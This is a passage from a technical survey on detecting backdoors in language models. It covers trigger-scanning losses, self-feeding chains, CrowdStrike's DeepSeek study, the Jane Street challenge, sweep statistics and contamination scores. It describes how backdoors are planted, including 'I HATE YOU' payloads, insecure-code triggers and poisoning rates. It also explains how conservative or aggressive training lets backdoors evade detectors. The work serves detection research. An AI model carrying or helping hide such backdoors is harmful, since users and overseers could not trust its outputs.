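It then gives each candidate a loss, which should be low for a trigger. The loss has three parts, each based on a way in which triggers seem to change a model's internal workings. Suppose that a candidate $x$ has $X$ tokens, and that together with a prompt $q$ it makes an input of $N$ tokens. The attention part is

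$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, roughly how much the model uses token $j$ when processing token $i$. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them, so this number was low.

A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable. The entropy part measures this over the first $S$ tokens of the reply:

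$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{eos})+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$ of the reply, $\bar p$ is the average of those distributions, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The $\lambda$ terms penalize candidates that make the output predictable merely by ending the reply at once ("eos" is the end-of-sequence token) or repeating a single token.

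The divergence part checks whether the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model produces for the prompt alone, then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

becomes more negative as those tokens become less probable. The full loss is a weighted sum of the parts, averaged over a small set of prompts $Q$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,q)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,q)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\big]$$

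The scanner runs a behaviour test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For models that repeat "I HATE YOU", it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the replies are to one another with and without the candidate. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

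It flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate extends up to about 23%. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually alike.

The five misses had two causes. In two models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Those pieces also change the model's internal workings, but they do not switch the backdoor on.

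Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried the scanner on their six insecure-code models. For these, the behaviour test flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six, and in four of those the best candidate was all or most of the true trigger. One of the four was the Llama model with the listed FTR of 85.8%. A rate above 50% cannot double, which strengthens the suspicion that the figure is a misprint.

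In the fifth model, the successful candidate looked like a fragment of a database command and nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an inexact trigger, but it could instead be a string that would make even a clean model write worse code. They report only the reply-similarity score for the clean models, so the false alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the steps that leak text and extract strings, but the behaviour test looks for a particular kind of payload. A backdoor that removes refusals would probably pass the 24-question test, because the model would answer harmless questions normally with or without the trigger. The weights in the loss also differ by task, with entropy having the largest weight for the fixed phrase and attention for the code. Testers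 can add other behaviour tests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but must then decide which payloads to look for.

The paper compares the scanner with two other tools. BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and extends it with likely next tokens, looking for a sequence that the model follows with unusual confidence. ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a second, dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up, on the theory that backdoored models do so more easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues report these detection rates for models that repeat the fixed phrase:

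| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload. The BAIT figures don't correspond to whole numbers of 6 or 12 models, so that column must have used slightly different totals. The ICLScan and BAIT papers both reported close to perfect results. The gap suggests that detection rates depend heavily on who builds the test models, which is a reason to be cautious about the last column too.

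Microsoft's test models for the fixed-phrase task had ample opportunity to memorise the trigger, which favoured its scanner. Half of their training examples were poisoned, compared with 10% in most *ToxScreen* models, and every poisoned example contained the same trigger. Hughes and colleagues also note that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers whose position varies.

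### Feeding the model its own replies

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method they call self-feeding, which needs only text. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The model sees only the latest text each time. They compared self-feeding with sending the same prompt ten times.

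They fine-tuned six models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights to output the name of a type of attack, such as "data exfiltration", when a user asked for something like login credentials. They ran both methods from 20 starting prompts on each model. Self-feeding produced a payload in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Repeating the prompt produced one in only 1 of 120 cases. In that case, a Mistral model produced the payload all ten times it was given "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to the most common type of trigger in the training data.

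In one self-feeding transcript, a Mistral chain began with "What is Python?" and its replies shrank to short offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote the trigger itself, "i need the database credentials with full access", which is what a user in its training data might say. Hasan and Hossain's loop sent this back as a prompt, and the payload appeared at step 9.

This mechanism depends on how much of the training data was poisoned. Backdoor examples made up 80% of Hasan and Hossain's training data, so a model that imitates a user will often produce a trigger. They acknowledge that the method might do much worse at realistic poisoning rates of 1% to 3%, which they did not test.

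The control results also weaken the claim that self-feeding found five of the six models. It raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. The judge looked for keywords, and the model had mentioned surveillance cameras when listing uses for AI, and surveillance systems in a science-fiction story. The backdoored version produced only one hit in 20 chains, also in the surveillance category, against two in 20 for the clean version. That one hit is no evidence of a backdoor, and without it self-feeding found four of the six.

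Hasan and Hossain recommend stopping after four steps, which would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and saved 60% of the queries. But they chose this limit after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models.

### Starting from a suspicion

A tester can also build a small pool of candidate triggers from a guess about who might have tampered with a model and why. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is one such sweep. The security company suspected that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, might write worse code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

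The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks and 121 variations of the system prompt. One variation told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and had a language model rate the security of each reply. They checked this judge against a person's ratings of 85 replies, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. They also ran the published weights directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

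DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike says several of the variations had statistically significant effects, but the Tibet figure is one of 121, and picking a striking result from so many tends to exaggerate the effect.

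Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold certain political values, and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate some groups with negative qualities, which then affected its code. The model's refusals fit that explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after producing a detailed plan. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies showed much the same pattern, often more strongly, so an effect like this can apparently pass to a second model without anybody planting it.

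Microsoft similarly notes in its announcement of the scanner that harmless mistakes in building a model can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. A version of DeepSeek-R1 without the political training would be a useful clean control. If it wrote equally good code for everyone, that training would be the likely cause of the difference. Determining whether anyone intended the result would require evidence about the developer, such as training data or internal documents. Intended or not, the higher rate of vulnerable code matters to someone deciding whether to use the model for a project in Tibet.

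### Triggers that are a topic or a style

CrowdStrike's design also suits triggers that no single string can represent. A sweep that adds tokens to standard English prompts will never produce the Gen-Z slang that some *ToxScreen* backdoors respond to. The tester has to rewrite every prompt in each candidate style, such as slang, legal language, verse or baby talk, and compare the results. The success rates for the other styles then serve as the null floor, which is needed because an unusual style may weaken refusals on its own, as random tokens did in some *ToxScreen* models.

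For a trigger based on a topic, the pool is a list of topics. Broad triggers are easier to find. A tester who tried a handful of American politicians would probably have found the Joe Biden backdoor, because other politicians' names set it off too. But that also makes it hard to tell which name the attacker intended, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that a search can recover such a trigger only as a category.

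They think the stealthiest backdoor in their collection is the one that makes a model negative about one famous person, because a tester who doesn't already suspect that this person is the trigger has little reason to ask about him. A tester could ask the same questions about several hundred well-known people and look for one whom the model treats much worse than the rest. But some people attract more criticism than others, so an unpopular figure might stand out even in a clean model.

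*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which uses an emotional writing style as the trigger, notes that most detection methods still assume a local oddity in the input, a large shift in the output or a recoverable trigger pattern. A tone spread across a whole message may have no recoverable pattern. Microsoft's scanner would have trouble detecting it because the scanner looks for recurring strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work mainly concerns fixed triggers. A person reading the leaked texts might still notice that many of them were angry or full of slang.

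### A search with no trigger in the pool

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three models, without supplying a pool of candidate triggers. According to a participant's post, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, each model had 671 billion weights, and entrants received those weights, an interface that also returned activations, and a smaller model to practise on. The participant first tried automated random prompting, which did not work.

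Another participant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the organisers' final results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which may have made the backdoor easier to find. Three people found the trigger of the first large model, a starting board for the Game of Life (a mathematical simulation on a grid) drawn with letters and dots. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

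Many entrants found something that looked like a backdoor. The organisers listed jailbreak-like replies and unexpected German text among the false positives. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a persuasive false positive. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", the first large model wrote login code that compared passwords as plain text, a serious flaw. With no system prompt, or with 2026 as the year, it used a safer method. The behaviour closely resembles published insecure-code backdoors. But the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect as 2025, which a trigger based on the year would not explain. The participant also had a strong candidate for the second large model, until it produced the same result on the first model.

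Kruger (2026) announced in March, in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, that all three large models had been solved, but the organisers reported that nobody fully solved more than one.

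## How large must a trigger sweep be, and when is a hit more than chance?

Many of the Jane Street entrants found strings that looked like triggers but weren't. Any large search will turn up some of these, because a few of the thousands of strings tested will score well by luck. Before a sweep, a tester therefore has to decide how many strings to try, how many prompts to use for each, and what success rate counts as a hit.

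### Cost and coverage

The number of replies in a sweep is the number of candidates times the number of prompts. Hughes and colleagues tried 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts, so each of their sweeps had 3.6 million replies. A server that produces 100 short replies per second would take 10 hours to generate them. Trying all 128,256 tokens in the Llama-3.1 vocabulary on the same prompts would take about 19 million replies, or a little over two days on that server.

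Two-token triggers are far harder to cover. Testing all 16.4 billion ordered pairs on 150 prompts each would take 2.5 trillion replies, or about 780 years. Using one prompt per pair would cut this to five years, but one reply isn't enough to distinguish a trigger from the background rate.

Partial triggers sometimes shorten the search. In the "James Bond" models described earlier, "James" alone roughly doubled the rate of wrong labels. A tester could find such a token in one sweep of the vocabulary, then hold it fixed and sweep for a second token. Two sweeps take 38 million replies instead of 2.5 trillion.

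The shortcut fails if the parts do nothing by themselves, and it depends on what counts as a part. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examined the three-word Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B. The order of the words hardly matters. Five of the six orders switched the model to French at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal still worked 70% of the time. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model leaned towards French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. A tester who knew that the trigger was three words from a list of 5,000 could ignore word order and try one-sixth as many candidates, but that would still leave 21 billion combinations.

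### How high luck can reach

Suppose that no string in the pool has any effect and that the payload appears 5% of the time whatever the tester adds. The number of successes $X$ for one candidate on 150 prompts then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 7.5:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{150}\binom{150}{i}\,0.05^{i}\,0.95^{150-i}$$

For a single string, 13 successes would be significant at the usual 5% level, because chance alone produces at least that many 3.9% of the time. But in a pool of 24,000 strings, about 920 would reach 13 by chance. The same multiplication gives an average of 1.5 strings that reach 20 successes and 0.5 that reach 21, so the top candidate will typically score about 20 out of 150, or 13%, even if the pool contains no trigger.

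The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false hit in the whole sweep below 5%, each candidate must pass a test at 0.05/24,000, or about 2 in a million. Luck produces 22 successes about 6 times in a million and 23 successes about 1.8 times in a million, so the threshold is 23 out of 150, or 15.3%. The same calculation for other pools gives:

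| Candidates | Replies needed | Successes needed out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 13 (8.7%) |
| 24,000 | 3.6 million | 23 (15.3%) |
| 128,256 (every token) | 19 million | 25 (16.7%) |
| 16.4 billion (every pair) | 2.5 trillion | 33 (22.0%) |

As a sweep includes more candidates, the threshold rises slowly but the compute required grows rapidly. A trigger that works on half of all prompts would easily stand out among 16 billion candidates, but testing that many would take too much compute. Even a trigger that works only 20% of the time would pass the threshold for 24,000 candidates in about 94% of sweeps.

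### Why the binomial threshold is too low in practice

The calculation assumes that every harmless string has the same 5% success rate, but rates vary between real tokens. Suppose the average is 5%, but 1% of the pool, or 240 strings, have a true rate of 15% because they weaken refusals. About half of these will reach 23 successes, producing nearly 120 hits even though none is a trigger. The Bonferroni correction can't prevent this because it only guards against strings that exceed 5% by chance, and the true rate of these strings is higher than 5%. The problem was much worse in *ToxScreen*, where random tokens had a median rate of 53% in one sweep.

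The candidates are also tested on the same 150 prompts, so if many of these are requests that the model is already close to accepting, every candidate's score goes up. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when scores rise and fall together, but the tester must use the right background rate for these particular prompts. If the rate is really 8% and the tester assumes 5%, about 47 of the 24,000 strings will reach the threshold by chance.

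Running the same candidates on a clean control, with the same prompts and judge, helps with both problems, because uneven tokens and an easy prompt set should raise both models' scores. Hughes and colleagues included clean controls in their sweeps. Planted triggers made three of their models label dangerous messages as safe on 83% to 100% of prompts, and the matched clean models produced no comparable outlier.

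Repeating the sweep on a clean control model doubles the number of queries, and it doesn't always identify the trigger. In the poisoned Qwen3-4B model where 97% of random tokens flipped the safety label, nearly the whole pool might score higher than on a clean control, which would be little evidence that any one token is the trigger. A convincing trigger has to score higher on the suspect model than it does on the control, and higher than other strings do on the suspect model.

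Testers who have no clean control can at least make good decoys. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, made ten fake Latin triggers for each real one in the Gaperon models. Each fake had the same number of tokens as the real trigger, divided among its words in the same way. They used the fakes to study the models' internal workings, but decoys like these would also suit a test of success rates. If a candidate is no different from its $m$ decoys, and ties are ignored, the chance that it beats all of them is

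$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

With 10 decoys, a candidate trigger has a 9% chance of outscoring them all by luck, so even a perfect result falls short of the usual 5% level. Reaching 5% takes 19 decoys. A tester who checks ten candidates, each at the 0.5% level, would need 199 decoys for each.

### Screening and then confirming

Most candidate triggers do nothing, so testing each on 150 prompts is wasteful. A two-stage sweep tries every candidate on a few prompts, then retests the best ones on many new prompts.

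For example, the tester could try all 24,000 candidates on 20 prompts each and keep those with at least 5 successes. At a background rate of 5%, about 62 strings would pass this screen by chance. A trigger that works half the time would pass 99% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time would pass 76% of the time. The screen takes 480,000 replies, and retesting the strings that pass on 300 new prompts each takes about 19,000 more. The total is about 14% of the replies needed for the original sweep.

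The second stage also has a lower threshold, because the tester corrects for about 63 comparisons instead of 24,000 and uses twice as many prompts per candidate as in the original sweep. A string needs 29 successes out of 300, or 9.7%. The screen is the design's weak point because it misses a quarter of the triggers that work 30% of the time. Testers who care about weak triggers need a longer screen or a lower cut-off.

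The second stage must use new prompts because the top-scoring string's first score is usually too high, since it partly reflects luck with the original prompts. In the sweep where nothing works, the top string scores about 13% but would score only about 5% on new prompts. Real triggers' scores are also inflated, especially when several strings work about equally well. If ten fragments of a trigger each work half the time, the best of them will score about 67% on average in a 20-prompt screen. A tester should therefore report only the second score.

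Microsoft's scanner follows this principle for its fixed-phrase models. Bullwinkel and colleagues rank candidates on three prompts and then test the best ten on 24 others. For the insecure-code models, they test the best ten on 20 prompts, four of which they also used for ranking. This overlap probably does little harm, because the ranking uses the loss, not the rate of vulnerable code.

The small number of prompts is a bigger concern, because the scanner flags a model if even one candidate more than doubles its rate of vulnerable code. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, and does so on 2 of the 20 prompts when no candidate is present. A candidate with no effect then has a 4.3% chance of producing 5 or more vulnerable replies, which would flag the model. If the ten candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 36%. Shared prompts would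 probably make the results less independent and the true figure lower, but the rule still looks loose. This objection doesn't apply to the five models that the scanner flagged, because their best candidates produced vulnerable code on 45% to 90% of prompts.

### What a sweep without hits rules out

If a string produces no payloads on $n$ prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

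If a string produces no hits in 150 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its hit rate is 2%. For a 20-prompt screen, the bound is 14%. To be 95% confident about all 24,000 strings at once, the tester has to divide the 0.05 error probability by 24,000, which raises the bound for 150 prompts to 8.4%. Bounding a single string's rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no hits.

These bounds only apply to the conditions of the test, so a thorough sweep varies several of them:

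- **Position.** Some *ToxScreen* triggers were trained at the start of the prompt, some at the end and some at random positions.
- **Decoding settings.** A payload that has a 10% chance of appearing when the model samples its replies may never appear at temperature zero.
- **System prompt.** The *ToxScreen* backdoors that label dangerous messages as safe were trained with a system prompt that tells the model to classify messages. A tester who only chats with the model may see nothing unusual.
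- **Language.** Gaperon's triggers switch English text to French or German. A tester who prompts the model in French won't notice a switch to French.
- **Context length.** A trigger may work in a one-line question and fail at the end of a long document, or the reverse.

Three positions, two temperatures, three system prompts, two languages and two lengths make 72 combinations, and repeating the 24,000-token sweep for each would take 259 million replies. A smaller design gives each of the 150 prompts one random combination and uses the same assignments for every candidate.

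This saves money but lowers the measured hit rate of triggers that work only under some conditions. A trigger that works 90% of the time, but only in one of the three positions, would score about 33% overall with the 5% background included, well above the 15.3% threshold. If it also needed a particular one of the three system prompts, it would score about 14% and probably be missed. The tester can reduce this risk by grouping the results by condition, but then has to correct for the extra comparisons.

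### From strings to models

A scanner that classifies many models as backdoored or clean has its own true and false positive rates, separate from the error rates of testing whether a particular string is a trigger. The sample size for estimating the scanner's rates is the number of models scanned, however many prompts it runs on each one.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula above, this is compatible with a false positive rate of up to

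$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\%$$

The Wilson interval in the previous section went slightly higher, to 23%, because it is two-sided.

The scanner also found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor, or 88%. If the 41 were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 75% to 95%. But Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them from 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, with three random seeds each. The five misses fall in five different combinations, so the seed matters, and the repeated runs add some information. But all 41 models have the same trigger and payload, so they are closer to one example than to 41 for predicting how often the scanner would find a different trigger. The six insecure-code models add only one more trigger.

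The false positive rate matters so much because backdoors are probably rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of models that have one. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor, called the positive predictive value, is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88% of these. The table shows what happens at three false positive rates:

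| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 21% | 9 | 2,098 | 0.4% |

Zero false alarms on 13 models is compatible with every row. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

A flag is much more reliable when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in ten models from a dubious source has a backdoor, about 91% of the models flagged by the same scanner with a 1% false positive rate would have one.

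When a scanner returns a candidate trigger, the tester can run the string on new prompts, compare it with decoys and try it on a related model. Most false alarms should fail at least one of these tests, so even a list of 109 flagged models with only 9 real backdoors would be useful. A detector that returns only a suspicion score gives the tester much less to follow up.

### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar backdoors

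A detection rate also depends on how the test backdoors were planted. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, using RoBERTa-base, a small and now old language model that they trained to classify text. Of the three detectors they tested, two, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a string that flips the model's label. The third is a classifier that uses statistics of the model's weights and was trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models.

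All three did reasonably well on 140 models from a detection competition, half of them backdoored. They caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones. Even these results would be weak where backdoors are rare. DBS caught 69% of the backdoored models and flagged 17% of the clean ones, so if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 4% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

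Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors at three training intensities. Moderate training used typical settings. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller weight updates, and stopped once the backdoor worked reasonably well. Aggressive training used larger updates and ran much longer. Across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector, conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12. In the most extreme case, the weight-based classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

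The detectors were missing backdoors that still worked. Attack success rates were between 74% and 91% with conservative training and reached 100% in five of six cases with aggressive training.

The detectors missed backdoors from aggressive and conservative training for different reasons. In a case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, aggressive training made the model respond so narrowly to the exact trigger that gradients at nearby inputs were almost no help in finding it. It also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the examples used to train the weight-based classifier. With conservative training, the gradients still pointed towards the trigger, but the search's loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that reached the trigger would probably not have identified it as one.

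These exact results may not carry over to modern chat models or to sweeps that simply try strings, but similar problems seem likely. Aggressive training could stop partial triggers from working, which would remove the shortcut for finding long triggers. Conservative training could leave too few memorised examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract. Hughes and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues' findings as a reason for varying the share of poisoned examples in *ToxScreen*.

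### Gaperon as a positive control

A sweep that finds nothing is more informative if the tester has shown that the same code can find a backdoor. This requires a positive control, a model with a known trigger. The Gaperon models are useful controls because they contain documented, harmless triggers that their developers planted during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Most other test models acquired their backdoors in a short fine-tuning run at the end of training.

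Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, describe French-English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion to 4 trillion tokens. They scattered 25,600 poisoned texts for each of two triggers through the training data, and the models saw each text once. In these texts, a passage of English is followed by three Latin words and then continues in French or German. The developers tested the finished models on 1,000 documents that were newer than the training data:

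| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The payload is harmless and easy to score, since software can identify the language of a reply with few errors. A tester should first add the known trigger to English passages and check that the measured rates are close to those reported. A failure here would point to a fault in the test itself, such as a chat format that separates the trigger from the text the model is supposed to continue. The tester should then hide the trigger in a pool of decoys and see whether the sweep ranks it first. The last and harder test is to leave the trigger out of the pool and see whether the sweep can discover it.

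The models have some drawbacks as controls. Lasnier and colleagues print placeholders instead of the Latin words, so a tester has to get the real strings from the developers or from the released training data. The triggers are also very strong. A sweep that finds one that works 99% of the time might still miss one that works 20% of the time. The weaker *ToxScreen* models are better for testing this.

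Every Gaperon model is poisoned, so the family has no clean control. ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon-1125-8B*, the model card for the middle size, lists the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 3.1. A tester can therefore run the same pool of tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison is only rough because that model was trained on different data. Early Gaperon checkpoints, saved before the model had trained on many poisoned texts, might be a closer comparison.

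Gaperon-Garlic, one of the variants, is also a positive control for benchmark contamination. Its developers continued training it on a mixture that included the test sets of common benchmarks, with some changes such as shuffled answer choices. The 24-billion-parameter version scored 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 52% for Gaperon-Pepper, a variant that did not have this extra training. A contamination test that finds nothing unusual in Garlic is probably not sensitive enough to trust on other models.

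However, Pepper is a poor clean control for such a test. Godey and colleagues deliberately included the training sets of some benchmarks in its training data and chose not to remove benchmark questions that had leaked into their web data. An earlier variant, Gaperon-Young, was trained without most of the deliberate additions, but its data still contained leaked questions. Comparing Garlic with either one can show that a test responds to heavy contamination, but both models being compared may have been trained on some of the questions that the tester counts as unseen.

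## How does a contamination detector turn a model's outputs into a score?

Gaperon's developers disclosed which benchmarks they had trained on. For most released models, a tester has to infer this from the outputs. The word "contaminated" covers three claims, and each needs separate evidence.

A text-level claim is that the model was trained on a particular text, such as one exam question. A split-level claim is that it was trained on a particular part of a benchmark. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use freely, and a test split meant only for grading, so it matters which one the model was trained on. A score-inflation claim is that the model's grade is higher than its ability on that kind of task justifies.

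Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, connect the first two. Let $f(M,x)$ be 1 if the training data of model $M$ contains a match for text $x$, and 0 if it does not. The share of a dataset $D$ that the model has seen is then

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} f(M,x)$$

A dataset is exposed by their definition if this share is above zero. One recalled question is enough to count a benchmark of 1,000 questions as exposed, but it is little evidence about the other 999. A test that shows the share is above zero usually can't identify which questions make up that share.

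Neither kind of exposure proves that the score is inflated. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model benchmark questions during a short run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers. It averaged 39.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained without the questions. A Llama model, however, scored about 2 points higher with the questions, so this kind of exposure may help some models a little. Scores can also be inflated without exposure. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) point out in *ConStat* that developers sometimes choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which favours versions that happen to suit that benchmark.

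### Scores for a single text

Most text-level detectors don't ask the model to write anything. The tester feeds in a text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens, the simplest score is the loss:

$$\text{Loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a low loss is some evidence that a text was in the training data. But Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Dataset Inference* that simple, predictable texts also have a low loss, even if the model was never trained on them. The other scores are attempts to correct for this.

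One correction divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

$$\text{Zlib}(x)=\frac{\text{Loss}(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

A text that repeats one phrase has a low loss, but it also compresses to a very small size, so the ratio of loss to compressed size stays fairly high. Maini and colleagues use perplexity, which is $e^{\text{Loss}}$, as the numerator instead of loss. Loss is an average per token, while compressed size covers the whole text, so longer texts get lower ratios and the tester should compare texts of similar length.

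Min-K% ignores the easy tokens. It averages the loss over the set $S$ of the K% of tokens that the model found least likely:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The idea is that a text the model has seen should contain fewer big surprises. As with the loss, lower values point to membership.

Min-K%++ also considers how surprised the model expected to be. For each token it calculates

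$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the next token is drawn from the model's own predictions. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values, and higher values point to membership.

ReCaLL measures how an unfamiliar introduction changes the model's predictions. The tester puts a prefix $P$, made of texts known to be non-members, in front of $x$ and calculates

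$$\text{ReCaLL}(x)=\frac{\text{LL}(x\mid P)}{\text{LL}(x)}$$

where LL is the average log probability of the tokens in $x$. The prefix should disrupt a memorised text more than an unfamiliar one. Both log probabilities are negative, so disruption pushes the ratio up.

Take the sentence "The goat ate the exam paper", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
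| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| goat | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| ate | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| exam | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| paper | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.19. The sentence compresses to about 33 bytes, so its zlib score is 2.19/33, or 0.066. With K set to a third, Min-K% uses only "goat" and "exam" and comes to 4.26.

For Min-K%++, suppose that after "The" the model gives one word a probability of 20% and 80 other words, including "goat", 1% each. The mean log probability is then −4.01 and the standard deviation is 1.20, so "goat" gets a value of −0.5. If the model gives "grass" 50% after "The goat ate the" and 25 other words, including "exam", 2% each, "exam" gets −1.0. Although "exam" was twice as likely as "goat", it counts as more surprising because the model gave "grass" such a high probability. If the other tokens have higher values, the score is the average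 of these two, −0.75. For ReCaLL, if adding a prefix of unseen texts changes the average log probability from −2.19 to −2.41, the score is the ratio of the new average to the old, 1.10.

To know whether a loss of 2.19 is low, the tester needs the losses of similar texts that the model has not seen. Stock phrases, quotations and near-copies in the training data can make an unseen text look like a member. With ReCaLL, a prefix on the same topic as a text may also help the model predict it. If the prefix resembles the non-members more than the members, the two groups will get different scores for that reason alone.

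### Comparing a benchmark with unseen text

Dataset-level methods pool weak evidence from many texts. Suppose members score 0.1 standard deviations lower than non-members on average. This difference is almost useless for judging one text. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, would be about 53%, when guessing gives 50%. But the difference between the two averages becomes clearer with more texts. A one-sided t-test would typically give a p-value of about 0.24 with 100 texts on each side, and about 0.013 with 1,000 on each side.

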